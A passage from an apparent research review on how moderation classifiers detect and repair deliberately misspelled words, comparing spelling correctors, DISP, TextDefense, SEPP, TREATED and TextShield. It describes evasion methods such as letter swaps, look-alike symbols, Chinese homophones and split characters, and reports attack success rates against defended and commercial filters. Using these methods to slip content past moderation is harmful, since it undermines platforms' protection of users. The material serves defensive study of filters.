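To make that guess, Gong and colleagues first compare every word with a vocabulary. For comments and emails, the vocabulary consists of words that occur more than 100 times in a collection of English Wikipedia text. If a word is missing, the program lists the vocabulary words at the smallest Damerau–Levenshtein distance from it. For "stupd", the list includes "stupid" and "stud".

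The program then measures how well each candidate fits the surrounding words. It represents every word by a vector learned from the words it usually appears with, so words used in similar contexts have similar vectors. A candidate fits well if a mixture of its neighbours' vectors comes close to its own vector. Let u be the candidate's vector and v₁ to vₙ the vectors of the words at most p places to its left or right. The distance from the candidate to this context is

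dₚ(u) = min ‖a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ − u‖² / ‖u‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector. The numbers a₁ to aₙ can take any values, and "min" means that the program uses the values that bring the mixture closest to u. The set of all possible mixtures is called the span of the context words.

Suppose the vectors have only three numbers, and the two neighbouring words have the invented vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Their mixtures can match any first and second number, but the third is always 0. If "stupid" has the vector (2, 2, 1), the closest mixture is (2, 2, 0), which misses by 1. The vector's length is 3, so the distance is 1²/3, or 0.33. If "stud" has the vector (1, 2, 2), also of length 3, the closest mixture misses by 2 and the distance is 2²/3, or 1.33. The program chooses "stupid" because its distance is smaller.

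Words next to the misspelling usually say more about it than distant ones. In "the stu\*pid and stubborn administrators", "stubborn" suggests a negative adjective about character, while "administrators" only suggests an adjective that can describe people. Gong and colleagues therefore calculate the distance for four window sizes and give the narrow windows more weight:

d(u) = d₁(u) + d₂(u)/2 + d₃(u)/3 + d₄(u)/4

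The table shows the share of misspelled keywords that this method and three general spelling checkers restored correctly.

| | Toxic comments | Spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| Ekphrasis | 0.713 | 0.639 |
| PyEnchant | 0.476 | 0.618 |
| Google spell checker | 0.323 | 0.526 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method. Gong and colleagues adjusted their vectors to the kind of text they tested on, which the other tools could not do, and some spelling checkers cannot handle symbols inside words. PyEnchant, for example, turned "stu\*pid" into "sch\*pid", although Ekphrasis and the Google tool corrected it. Context clearly helped in other cases. In "anti American ahte groups", the new method correctly chose "hate", while Ekphrasis changed "ahte" to "ate" and the Google tool left it unchanged.

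The method's first step skips words that are in the vocabulary, so it misses edits that turn one such word into another. For example, removing two letters from "stupid" can give "stud", which the program would not examine.

Gong and colleagues also tried their corrector on real misspellings, using 571 tweets from a collection labelled as racist, sexist or neither. For these tweets they added common internet slang to the vocabulary, so that the corrector would leave words like "lol" alone. Correction raised a classifier's F1 for racist tweets from 0.623 to 0.660, but lowered it for sexist tweets from 0.701 to 0.692. In one sexist tweet, the corrector changed "kys", a common abbreviation for "kill yourself", to "keys", and the classifier then misclassified the tweet. In another it changed "nsw", probably the Australian state of New South Wales, to "new".

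Nobody had labelled which of these tweets contained deliberate misspellings, so the test cannot show whether the gain came from undoing evasion or from fixing typos. The corrector treats both alike. This may be good enough for a filter that only restores a word and classifies the message again, since "you are stupd" is an insult whether or not the writer meant to drop the i. But a platform that wants to penalise people for evading its filter needs to know which misspellings were deliberate.

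### How DISP finds and replaces altered words

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) describes DISP, a system that uses a trained model to pick out altered words. DISP processes text before it reaches an existing classifier, which needs no retraining.

The first part of DISP, the discriminator, is a BERT model that reads the whole text and calculates a vector of 768 numbers for each word in its context. A simple formula turns this vector into one score for "altered" and another for "unaltered", and the word gets the label with the higher score. Zhou and colleagues trained the discriminator on film reviews in which a program had altered words, with new alterations in each round of training. Since the program made the alterations, nobody had to label the words by hand. Some alterations inserted, deleted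 or swapped letters, as in "beast", "bet" or "bets" for "best". Others replaced the whole word with a random one or one with a similar vector.

The second part, the embedding estimator, replaces each word that the discriminator has marked. It puts a placeholder in the word's position and uses the two words on either side to predict a vector of 300 numbers for the missing word. DISP then inserts the dictionary word whose vector is closest to the prediction. The estimator learns from unaltered text by hiding one word at a time and reducing the difference between its prediction and the hidden word's true vector.

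The placeholder hides the misspelled word from the estimator. This is useful when an attacker has put in an unrelated word, but with a typo it removes the best clue to the intended word. DISP replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", which was close enough for the classifier. In "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", the misspelled word comes last, so the estimator could use at most the two words before it, "a word", which don't indicate the reviewer's opinion. DISP replaced the misspelled word with "that", and the classifier labeled the sentence positive. A spelling checker could probably have repaired this word from its letters alone.

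Zhou and colleagues tested DISP on two collections of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. SST-2 consists of single sentences averaging 19 words, and IMDb of full reviews averaging 262. For each text, they generated 50 altered versions and kept one that changed the classifier's answer. If none did, they kept the version that left the classifier least confident. The edits they kept therefore tend to fall on words that are critical to the label, although they did not choose those words directly.

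The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. The last column averages over the three kinds of letter changes and the two kinds of word replacement.

| | Unaltered text | Inserted letter | All five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, no defence | 92.3 | 65.0 | 63.5 |
| SST-2, spelling checker | 91.7 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| SST-2, DISP | 92.3 | 82.8 | 80.8 |
| SST-2, both | 92.0 | 91.3 | 85.0 |
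| IMDb, no defence | 94.3 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| IMDb, spelling checker | 91.9 | 88.3 | 87.8 |
| IMDb, DISP | 93.8 | 93.1 | 93.1 |
| IMDb, both | 94.0 | 93.2 | 90.9 |

In short sentences, the spelling checker repaired inserted letters much better than DISP did. Even when Zhou and colleagues gave DISP the correct word for every position it had marked, accuracy reached only 87.7%, because the discriminator had missed some of the altered words. DISP did better on replaced words, which a spelling checker would not flag because they are spelled correctly.

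When the longer reviews were unaltered, the spelling checker lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 91.9% by over-correcting them. Zhou and colleagues name over-correction as the reason adding the checker to DISP sometimes made the results worse.

DISP also kept most of its benefit when trained on IMDb and used on SST-2, where average accuracy under attack was 80.1% instead of 80.8%. But both datasets are about films, so the result is little evidence of how well DISP would work on chat messages or news comments.

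### Using a spelling checker as a detector

Zhou and colleagues could compare a spelling checker with DISP's discriminator because both mark words as suspicious. Recall and precision here are measured per word rather than per message. The table covers inserted letters, and its last column is calculated from the other two.

| | Recall | Precision | Innocent words flagged per altered word |
|---|---|---|---|
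| SST-2, spelling checker | 0.937 | 0.509 | 0.90 |
| SST-2, DISP | 0.887 | 0.973 | 0.03 |
| IMDb, spelling checker | 0.937 | 0.043 | 20.9 |
| IMDb, DISP | 0.507 | 0.915 | 0.05 |

In the IMDb reviews, the spelling checker found nearly all the words the program had altered, but it flagged about 22 words for each altered word. DISP found only half of the altered words, but more than nine in ten of its flags were correct.

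Most of the difference between the checker's precision on SST-2 and IMDb comes from text length, because an IMDb review has many more unaltered words to flag by mistake. Assuming one altered word per text, the checker flagged about 5% of the unaltered words in SST-2 and 8% in IMDb. Even if it had flagged only 5% in IMDb, its precision there would have been only about 7%.

Most of the 21 unedited words flagged per review were probably names, slang and other words missing from the checker's dictionary, since film reviewers surely don't misspell one word in every 12 or 13. A spelling checker used as a detector flags an actor's surname missing from its dictionary just as it flags "stupd". Zhou and colleagues attribute the low precision to the checker's tendency to overcorrect.

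The share of correct flags would be much lower in real use, because every review in this test contained an attack. If only one review in 100 did, and both methods still flagged words that had not been attacked at the same rate as in the test, about one in 2,200 of the spelling checker's flags would be correct, compared with about one in ten of DISP's. A spelling checker can therefore repair short texts well and still be useless for finding the people who attack a filter.

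The number of false alarms DISP raises also depends on the kind of attack. The spelling checker flagged about 21 unaltered words per altered word in each of the five IMDb tests. DISP's figure ranged from 0.05 for inserted letters to 0.8 when the program replaced a word with one that has a similar vector. Zhou and colleagues don't explain the difference, but an out-of-place word may make its neighbours look altered too.

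### The innocent misspellings that nobody labelled

DISP's precision of 0.915 doesn't show whether it can tell deliberate edits from ordinary typos, because the test treats any word that the program had not edited as "innocent", and nearly all such words are spelled correctly. The reviewers' own typos are among these words, but nobody counted or labelled them.

DISP's published precision doesn't show whether it can tell adversarial edits from real typos. In the test with inserted letters, DISP flagged about five unaltered words per 100 reviews, again assuming one altered word in each. If ten of those reviews each contained a real typo, all five false alarms could have been typos, and DISP would have flagged half of the typos, the same rate as for adversarial edits. But if every review contained a real typo, DISP flagged at most 5% of them and could tell the two apart quite well.

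The training data had the same gap. It labeled typos already in the reviews "unaltered" and very similar errors made by the program "altered". The discriminator may have learned to leave common human misspellings such as "definately" alone, which would protect innocent writers but also let evaders use those misspellings undetected. Or it may have learned some pattern specific to the program's random edits, which people's edits might not share. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) checked the output of TextBugger, a program known for imitating human typos, and found only 51.6% of its misspellings on Reddit and 7.1% in comments on news sites.

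To settle the question, someone would have to label a sample of the reviewers' own misspellings and measure how often DISP flags them, separately for label-critical words and other words. Zhou and colleagues didn't need to do this because they aimed to keep the classifier accurate, and for that it doesn't matter who caused an error if DISP replaces the word with a suitable one.

### What later detectors changed

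Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, ran DISP on complete, unaltered texts. DISP wrongly flagged 9.4% of the IMDb reviews and 11.9% of the SST-2 sentences. One SST-2 sentence describes a skating video "interspliced" with war footage. The word is the reviewer's own, probably a blend of "interspersed" and "spliced". It does not occur in the training data, and DISP replaced it with a comma.

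Mozes and colleagues used a simpler signal, word rarity. Attacks that swap in synonyms tend to use rarer words than the originals, so their detector replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence in its answer drops sharply. On IMDb it caught between 76% and 92% of attacks, depending on the type, while DISP caught between 64% and 88% at almost the same false-positive rate. They left misspellings out of the study because an edit that produces a non-word obviously makes the word rarer. Accidental typos do the same, so rarity cannot distinguish them from deliberate misspellings. The detector also had trouble with ordinary names, and in the sentence about the skating video it changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch".

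*RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no examples of attacks. It uses ELECTRA, a language model originally trained to spot words that another model had swapped into a sentence. It hides the five words that ELECTRA rates as most out of place and measures how much the classifier's confidence changes. With the threshold set to flag 10% of innocent texts, it caught between 96% and 100% of the attacks in 12 tests. At that threshold, if only 1% of texts are attacks, more than nine in ten flagged texts are innocent.

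All of those attacks replaced whole words. The paper leaves out misspellings on the grounds that spelling checkers can often filter them easily, but the IMDb results show that a checker would also flag many words no attacker had changed. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (Wang, Xiong and He, 2021) also used DISP for comparison and tested only synonyms. Much of the later progress in detection therefore provides little evidence about misspelled keywords.

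Some later work includes misspellings. *Exploring Gradient-Guided Masked Language Model to Detect Textual Adversarial Attacks* (2025) covers both replaced words and altered letters. It describes an attack as moving a text away from normal data, which an accidental typo also does. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* found that, for attacks that replace words, detectors do better when they rank the altered words correctly. It found no such correlation for DeepWordBug, which changes letters. A detector may thus correctly flag a text with altered letters without being able to locate the altered word, which is a drawback if a moderator has to check its decision.

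Other researchers stopped trying to identify altered words. *Data-Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation* (2022) cites DISP as an example of "fixing" misspelled words and instead builds word vectors that reflect spelling as well as meaning. A misspelled word gets a vector close to that of the original, so the classifier can use it without correction. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019) had already placed a word recognition model in front of the classifier. Neither approach needs to determine whether the writer misspelled a word on purpose.

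More recent evidence shows how well the usual signals pick up innocent errors. Zhu and colleagues, whose maths experiment showed the importance of placement, also built a detector for words with swapped letters. It takes a majority vote of three signals: how rare a word is, how unlikely a small language model finds it in context, and how many pieces the tokenizer cuts it into. The detector reached an F1 of 0.77 to 0.81. The swaps were random, to imitate careless typing, so none of the words it found was adversarial. About one word in ten was corrupted, far more than in most real messages, and precision would be lower where typos are rarer.

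Repairing the words was harder than finding them. The system restored the original word in 67% to 70% of cases, but this did not significantly improve accuracy for any of the four language models on either of two tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that a wrong but fluent replacement does more harm than the misspelled word. The misspelling "stupd" gives a model some sign that something is wrong, and changing it to "stud" removes that sign.

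## Detection from the classifier's own reaction

Some detectors ignore spelling and examine how the classifier responds to a text. Attack programs typically alter one influential word after another and stop as soon as the classifier's label changes, so the altered text tends to lie close to the boundary between two labels. Removing a single word from such a text can change the classifier's output a great deal, and another classifier may still give the original label. A detector can measure either effect.

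### How much each word contributes

*Con-Detect* is based on the observation that an attack has to change the label with as few edits as possible, which makes the text statistically different. Its CF-score, a cumulative measure of how much the input contributes to the classifier's output, is generally higher for attacked texts than for clean ones. The method needs no examples of attacks. The tests covered film reviews, fake news and news topics, and the attacks were TextFooler and PWWS, which swap in synonyms, and TextBugger, which also alters letters. In the best cases Con-Detect cut the attacks' success rate from 100% to 0%, and in the worst case only to about 70%. Even then the attacks needed twice as many queries to the classifier and had to change 50% more words.

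A low success rate for attackers doesn't make a detector usable, because one that rejected every message would also bring it down to 0%. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *TextDefense*, report false positives as well, for a related measure. They remove each word in turn and record how much the probability of the predicted label falls. If s₁ to sₙ are these changes for a text of n words, the score is

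H = −(|s₁| log |s₁| + |s₂| log |s₂| + … + |sₙ| log |sₙ|)

For a four-word text, H is about 0.03 (using natural logarithms) if removing any one word changes the probability by 0.001, and 0.92 if each removal changes it by 0.1. Clean reviews tend to have a low H because several words indicate the same rating, so removing any one of them changes the probability very little. In attacked reviews, many words that have little to do with the rating affect the output.

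TextDefense flags a text if H exceeds a threshold. Shen and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on a small set of attacked texts and their originals. For Amazon product reviews, a threshold of 0.06 caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 12% of clean reviews. They also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation). Against TextBugger, TextDefense reached an AUROC of 0.97 on Amazon reviews but 0.88 on abusive and ordinary tweets, which are closer to what a moderation system handles. DISP, the trained detector of altered words, reached 0.89 on the reviews and 0.79 on the tweets.

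According to Shen and colleagues, a misspelling raises the score because the classifier can't use the altered word and irrelevant words gain influence. A typo in the same word would raise it for the same reason. The spelling itself can be better evidence of intent. One of their attacked reviews contains "Greɑt", with a look-alike symbol that an ordinary English keyboard can't produce, but TextDefense doesn't check which symbol was used.

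Other detectors learn to recognize suspicious reactions. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (2022) trains a simple model on changes in a classifier's raw output scores to find words with an unusually large effect. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* hides up to 20 words, one at a time, and measures how much the direction of the classifier's vector for the whole text changes. The average change was 0.028 for attacked texts and 0.014 for clean ones. The ratio was almost the same when GPS hid randomly chosen words, so the instability affects the whole text and does not show which word was altered. On DeepWordBug's letter changes, GPS correctly classified 89.5% to 96.8% of texts as attacked or clean, depending on the dataset and classifier.

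### Disagreement between classifiers

A text that misleads one classifier often doesn't mislead another. *SEPP* (Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues, 2021) uses this to find attacks. If the classifier under attack gives its chosen label a probability of 0.68 and another classifier gives that label 0.11, the gap is 0.57. SEPP calculates this gap for every other classifier and counts how many of them choose a different label. A small neural network then uses these numbers, with no fixed threshold, to decide whether the text is adversarial.

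The table shows three film reviews from the paper. The classifier under attack is a convolutional network (CNN), an older design, and is compared with four other models.

| Review | CNN's label | Gaps to the other four | Classifiers that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative, unaltered | negative, 0.87 | 0.08, 0.08, 0.07, 0.17 | 0 |
| Same review, two synonyms swapped in | positive, 0.68 | 0.57, 0.46, 0.45, 0.35 | 4 |
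| Another negative review, unaltered | positive, 0.58 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.49, 0.53 | 4 |

The CNN mislabelled the last review although nobody had attacked it, and the gaps look just like those of an attack. This similarity helps if the aim is to repair wrong labels, because SEPP can correct both kinds of mistake. But it is a serious weakness if a platform wants to find people who evade its filter. The CNN mislabelled 11.1% of unaltered reviews, so a detector that flagged all of these mistakes would have a false-positive rate at least that high.

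In the detection tests, SEPP classified 96.3% or 97.6% of film reviews correctly, depending on the classifier under attack, and 94.3% or 96.8% of news items. All the attacks came from PWWS, which often makes the same substitutions in many texts. When Nguyen-Son and colleagues stopped PWWS from reusing substitutions, the accuracy of a BERT model trained to recognise attacked reviews from their wording fell from 92.7% to 50.9%, no better than guessing. SEPP's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 89.6%. The training set had also shrunk from 26,531 texts to 1,682, which probably explains part of BERT's fall, but BERT had clearly relied on the synonyms PWWS used most often. SEPP uses disagreement between classifiers, which depends much less on repeated substitutions.

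SEPP's results on misspellings come from a separate test of how well it restores correct labels. DeepWordBug lowered a BERT classifier's accuracy on short film reviews from 88.6% to 10.2%, and SEPP raised it to only 55.7%. The other classifiers probably misread many of the same misspellings, and if they all make the same mistake, there is no gap between their predictions to detect.

*TREATED* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2021) measured detection of altered letters directly. The method divides the part of a classifier that turns tokens into vectors and builds several versions that share all later stages, rather than training separate classifiers. The versions should agree on clean text and disagree on attacked text. For a CNN on film reviews, TREATED caught 96.2% of DeepWordBug's attacks and wrongly flagged 5.2% of clean reviews. For RoBERTa, a more capable relative of BERT, the figures were 58.6%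 and 16.1%.

### Only clean text for comparison

The next table shows what these rates would mean if one message in 100 were adversarial. The SEPP figures are based on the assumption that the 3.7% error rate was the same for attacked and clean reviews.

| Detector and test | Attacks caught | Clean texts flagged | Correct flags at a 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextDefense, Amazon reviews | 96% | 12% | 7% |
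| SEPP, synonyms, CNN | 96.3% | 3.7% | 21% |
| TREATED, altered letters, CNN | 96.2% | 5.2% | 16% |
| TREATED, altered letters, RoBERTa | 58.6% | 16.1% | 4% |

Even these low figures rest on the assumption that innocent people's writing resembles the clean texts. In all three tests, the innocent texts were the originals that a program had altered to make the attacked versions. GPS also used clean originals, and Con-Detect's central finding is a comparison with clean inputs. As with DISP, nobody measured how the detectors responded to typos the writers had made themselves.

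The way researchers generate attacks makes the problem worse. Nguyen-Son and colleagues start from texts that the classifier labels correctly, since an attacker has no need to change a text that is already mislabeled. This excludes genuine messages whose typos have already caused the classifier to mislabel them, the kind of innocent message that a reaction-based detector would be most likely to flag. The published rates show that attacked text differs from clean text, but testing whether it differs from misspelled text would require a set of innocent messages with real errors.

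### Accidental typos that change the label

*Adv-BERT* shows why such a test could give poor results. Its program introduced typos that a person could make at a keyboard, such as hitting a neighbouring key, dropping a letter or swapping two. To choose a word, it calculated how strongly a small change in each word's vector would affect the classifier's error. A typo in the most influential word sharply lowered BERT's accuracy on 872 film-review sentences, while one in the least influential word had little effect. Neighbouring-key errors, which people commonly make, lowered accuracy the most.

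In one of the paper's examples, misspelling "inspire" as "inspird" broke a label-critical word into the fragments "ins", "pi" and "rd". In another, "ut's a charming and often affecting journey", the typo is easy to see but did not change BERT's label.

The same contrast can occur in a single conversation. Suppose an angry user accidentally makes one spelling error in each of two messages. Filter A is the classifier that the platform wants to protect, and filter B is a second model that handles misspellings better. The table gives invented probabilities that each message is insulting.

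| Message | Filter A | Filter B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are an idiot | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| yiu are an idiot | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| you are an idipt | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

A detector based on disagreement would pass "yiu" and flag "idipt", even though the same person made both typos by hitting one wrong key. The numbers for "idipt" would be exactly the same if someone had typed it on purpose.

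This may happen often with real classifiers. When *Adv-BERT* tested two older classifiers on the typos it had chosen for BERT, their accuracy fell by about 6 percentage points, compared with about 23 for BERT. Many sentences with a single keyboard typo must therefore have made BERT disagree with the other two.

Defenders of reaction-based detection could reply that an attacker chooses an edit because it changes the label, while an ordinary typo can fall on any word. A changed label is therefore some evidence of an attack, and *Adv-BERT* allows a rough estimate of how strong that evidence is. One typo in a random word lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 86.1%, so about seven typos in 100 turned a correct label into a wrong one. Suppose 10,000 messages contain one misspelling each, and 100 of them come from attackers whose edits always change the label. The other 9,900 messages would produce about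 673 changed labels. A detector that flagged every changed label would flag about 773 messages, of which 13% would be adversarial, compared with 1% if it flagged every misspelling.

Real slips may do less damage than that. The program could try several typos on a word and stop when one changed the label, so it probably selected harmful typos even when the word was random. With ten typos per sentence in random words, accuracy fell to 39.3%, whereas typos with purely random effects should not push it much below the 50% or so expected from guessing between two labels. If real slips changed only two labels in 100, about a third of the flags would be correct.

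People overlook typos more easily in informative words, so the typos left in a finished message are not a random sample. In *Adv-BERT*'s test, ten people had three seconds to read each of 100 sentences with two typos. They noticed an error in an average of 15.8 sentences when the typos were in informative words, compared with 28.7 when they were in uninformative ones.

The usefulness of this signal also depends on the task. In a question-answering test, one typo in even the least influential word of a question cut the share of exactly correct answers from 80.4% to 41.8%. When almost any typo can change the output, a change is very weak evidence that the typo was deliberate.

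The argument from selection is also strongest for edits made by programs that test many versions of a message. A spammer who respells a word out of habit, without checking the filter's response, selects the edit much less carefully. Even when a program made the edit, a detector without the original text has to infer that the label changed, either from disagreement between classifiers or from the effect of removing words. Both signs can also appear when the classifier makes an ordinary mistake.

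### Traces of typos inside language models

Newer work looks for signs of typos in a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it calculates while processing a text. *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies Korean, which combines letters called jamo into syllable blocks. The block 감 consists of ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ, and leaving out the ㅁ turns 감기 ("a cold") into 가기 ("going"), which is also correctly spelled.

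A program added typos to 5% to 25% of the syllables in exam questions. For each of four models, Lee and Lee trained a linear classifier to separate clean questions from misspelled ones, using a weighted sum of the values in the model's hidden state at the last token. They trained it on three types of typo and tested it on a fourth in different questions. The average AUROC was between 0.905 and 0.943, depending on the model. Swapped letters were the easiest to detect and missing final consonants the hardest.

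The hidden states shifted in a similar way whether or not the model answered the misspelled question correctly. A detector can therefore use them to find a typo that has no effect on the output, which a detector based on changed labels would miss. But the program chose the syllables at random, so the classifier learned to recognise errors that weren't designed to mislead a model. Lee and Lee use the classifier to decide when a model should reason longer before answering.

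Detectors can also use hidden states to identify malicious requests, but *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) found that ordinary typos lowered one such detector's hit rate from 97.4% to 85.4% at a false-positive rate of 1%.

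## Correcting every misspelling without judging intent

"You are an idi0t" and "you are an idipt" are both insults, whatever caused the misspelling. If a program can restore "idiot" in both messages, an ordinary classifier can then detect the insult. Nobody has to guess the writer's intent or label training data by it, which is useful because readers find intent hard to judge. People who make innocent typos also benefit, because the classifier receives the words they meant to write and they aren't flagged for misspelling them.

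This approach works only if the corrector restores most altered words and leaves other text alone. Researchers have tested restoration quite thoroughly but have paid less attention to the damage correctors do to text that was already right.

### Recognising a word from its letters and neighbours

*Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* defends classifiers with a word recogniser that takes a whole sentence and predicts which of 10,000 known words the writer meant in each position. The recogniser is trained on ordinary sentences that a program has misspelled, so nobody has to label them, and the same recogniser can be used with several classifiers.

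For each word, the recogniser receives only the first letter, the last letter, and a count of each letter in between. Swapping two inner letters, as in "beuatiful" for "beautiful", therefore can't change its input or its prediction. A missing or extra letter does change the input, and the recogniser then has to rely on the other letters and the neighbouring words.

Many words are not among the 10,000, and for these the recogniser's output is "unknown". The paper compares three ways to handle them:

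- The system can keep the word as typed. This protects rare words that are spelled correctly, but it also lets unrecognised misspellings through.
- It can put "a" in the word's place. "A" is about equally common in positive and negative reviews, so it gives the classifier no misleading hint.
- It can consult a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of film reviews, with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

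An attack program tested the defence by trying every permitted edit to a film-review sentence until the classifier's answer changed. It could swap, drop, add or replace letters inside words of four or more letters, but it did not change the first or last letter. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| | Unaltered | One swap | One edit of any kind | Two edits of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 90.3 | 64.1 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
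| BERT with adversarial training | 89.6 | 69.2 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Recogniser, unknown words kept | 89.8 | 85.5 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3 | 89.1 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Recogniser, unknown words become "a" | 88.3 | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

One well-chosen swap cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 64.1%. Adversarial training, or further training on altered sentences the classifier got wrong, raised this only to 69.2%, because what BERT learned did not carry over to misspellings of new words. The recogniser restored accuracy to 85.5% when the system kept unknown words as typed, 88.3% when it replaced them with "a", and 89.1% when it passed them to the second recogniser. With "a" as the fallback, swaps had no effect, as expected from a recogniser that ignores the order of inner letters, but other edits still lowered accuracy considerably.

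### Why fewer distinct outputs help

An attacker who can test many misspellings needs only one that changes the classifier's answer, so the defence is stronger if the recogniser turns many misspellings into the same output. The paper measures this with sensitivity, which is the number of distinct outputs the recogniser produces from all permitted misspellings of a word, divided by the number of those misspellings.

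"Beautiful" has seven inner letters, which allow six swaps of neighbouring inner letters. All six give the recogniser the same input and produce one output, so the sensitivity is 1/6, or about 17%. If the word were outside the recogniser's vocabulary and the system kept it as typed, the classifier would receive six different strings, and the sensitivity would be 100%. Suppose each distinct string has an independent 5% chance of being misclassified. The attacker then has a 5% chance of success with one string and about a 26% chance with six.

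Across all four kinds of edit, average sensitivity for a classifier like BERT was 30.3% when the system kept unknown words, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the "a" fallback. This explains why, in the table, "a" protects better against edits of any kind even though the second recogniser restores words more accurately, with 6.9 errors per 100 words compared with 10.6. Always substituting the same wrong word can be safer than making corrections that are usually right but vary with the misspelling.

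*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) takes this idea further by giving groups of similar words a shared code. In the simplest version, any two words that could produce the same typo belong to one group, so "hate" and "have" get the same code. A more balanced version splits some groups to keep frequent words apart. The classifier receives only the codes, and the possible typos in a sentence usually lead to so few combinations of codes that a program can check them all. Jones and colleagues could therefore calculate accuracy against the worst possible attack with one edit in every word, and the balanced version averaged 71.3% over six language tasks. BERT with the word recogniser scored 35.3% against a much weaker attack that tried only some of the edits. However, the balanced version was much less accurate on unaltered text, at 76.1% compared with 86.2% for plain BERT.

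### Translating disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese

A Chinese corrector that can only replace one character with another can't remove an inserted symbol or rejoin a split character. *TextShield* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) instead treats correction as translation from disguised Chinese into ordinary Chinese. One part of the system processes the disguised sentence, and another generates a new sentence character by character, estimating the most likely next character from the disguised sentence and the characters generated so far. The new sentence can be shorter or longer than the disguised one.

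To train the translator, Li and colleagues generated 2 million pairs of disguised and ordinary sentences for each of two tasks, detecting abuse and detecting pornography. Their program inserted meaningless characters, converted words to pinyin, split characters into parts, replaced characters with their traditional forms, and substituted characters that look or sound similar. For example, it could turn 赌博 ("gambling") into 堵搏, which looks similar, or 色情 ("pornography") into 涩情, which is also pronounced sèqíng.

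The translator misses some disguises, so the classifier represents each character of the translated text in three ways:

- A meaning vector reflects the characters that usually appear near it.
- A shape vector comes from a small image of the character, which a neural network processes like a picture.
- A sound vector belongs to its pinyin, so 色 and 涩 share the vector for "se".

In one of the paper's examples, a comment calls an author an idiot and his novel rubbish. The undefended classifier rated the original comment 98.3% toxic but a disguised version 71.3% normal. The translator restored 智障 ("idiot") and removed a stray letter t, but it left 垃极 where the writer meant 垃圾 ("rubbish"). The toxicity score rose to 74.2% after translation and to 98.2% once the classifier also used the characters' shape and sound.

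Li and colleagues tested the system on ordinary social media posts and on 4,000 disguised posts that real users had written. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of one of the classifiers, a convolutional network. It includes only disguised posts with one altered word.

| | Ordinary posts, abuse | Ordinary posts, pornography | Disguised abuse | Disguised pornography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 88 | 90 | 49 | 50 |
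| With Pycorrector, a spelling corrector | 84 | 88 | 49 | 50 |
| With translation | 87 | 89 | 86 | 91 |
| With meaning, shape and sound | 87 | 89 | 71 | 78 |
| With both | 88 | 89 | 92 | 94 |

The result for disguised posts is encouraging because the translator was trained on edits made by a program but tested on edits made by people. Li and colleagues had modelled the program on real evasion, which probably helped. More than 98% of the real examples they examined fitted one of the program's six kinds of edit.

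The translator restored over 60% of words with inserted characters, but fewer than 20% of homophone substitutions in abusive posts and fewer than 30% in pornographic ones. A system that relied on translation alone would therefore miss many homophones. The sound vectors can make up for this without restoring the character, since they represent 涩情 and 色情 similarly.

An attack program that could query the whole defended system and alter several words per post still succeeded in 21.9% of attempts on abusive posts, compared with 86.0% against the undefended classifier. Misspelled pinyin, such as "zhi zha.ng" for 智障, was especially hard to defend against. Attacks on four commercial moderation services succeeded 87% to 94% of the time, but these figures are from 2020.

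All the disguised posts were toxic, so the test doesn't show what happens to harmless posts with the same kinds of respelling. The ordinary posts in the other test included harmless ones, which surely contained some typos and jokes, but Li and colleagues don't report results for them separately.

### Training a corrector on its own mistakes

Later work treats spelling errors and adversarial edits as one problem. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Feng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model called LIMIT to rewrite sentences containing either. They were responding to two weaknesses in existing correctors, which miss errors unlike the fairly uniform artificial ones they were trained on and change text that was already correct.

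To address the first weakness, LIMIT learns from its own bad corrections, which are the kinds of mistakes it would make in use. It produces 12 candidate corrections for each faulty sentence. A program ranks them by how closely they match the correct sentence, and training teaches the model to prefer the closer matches.

To limit over-correction, Feng and colleagues changed how LIMIT chooses each next piece of text. The usual method favours the most probable continuation. LIMIT adds a bonus for similarity to the input sentence:

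score = log(probability) + α × similarity

The number α sets the size of the bonus, and 0.5 worked best in their tests. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a message mentions a woman called 王薇. The model gives the more common character 微 a probability of 0.55 and the correct 薇 0.45, and their similarities to the input are 0.2 and 0.9. With natural logarithms, 微 scores −0.60 + 0.10 = −0.50 and 薇 scores −0.80 + 0.45 = −0.35, so LIMIT keeps the name. When 薇信 is written for 微信 (WeChat), the model might give 微 a probability of 0.95 in this context and 薇 0.05. With the same similarities, 微 would score 0.05 and 薇 −2.55, so LIMIT would restore the ordinary spelling.

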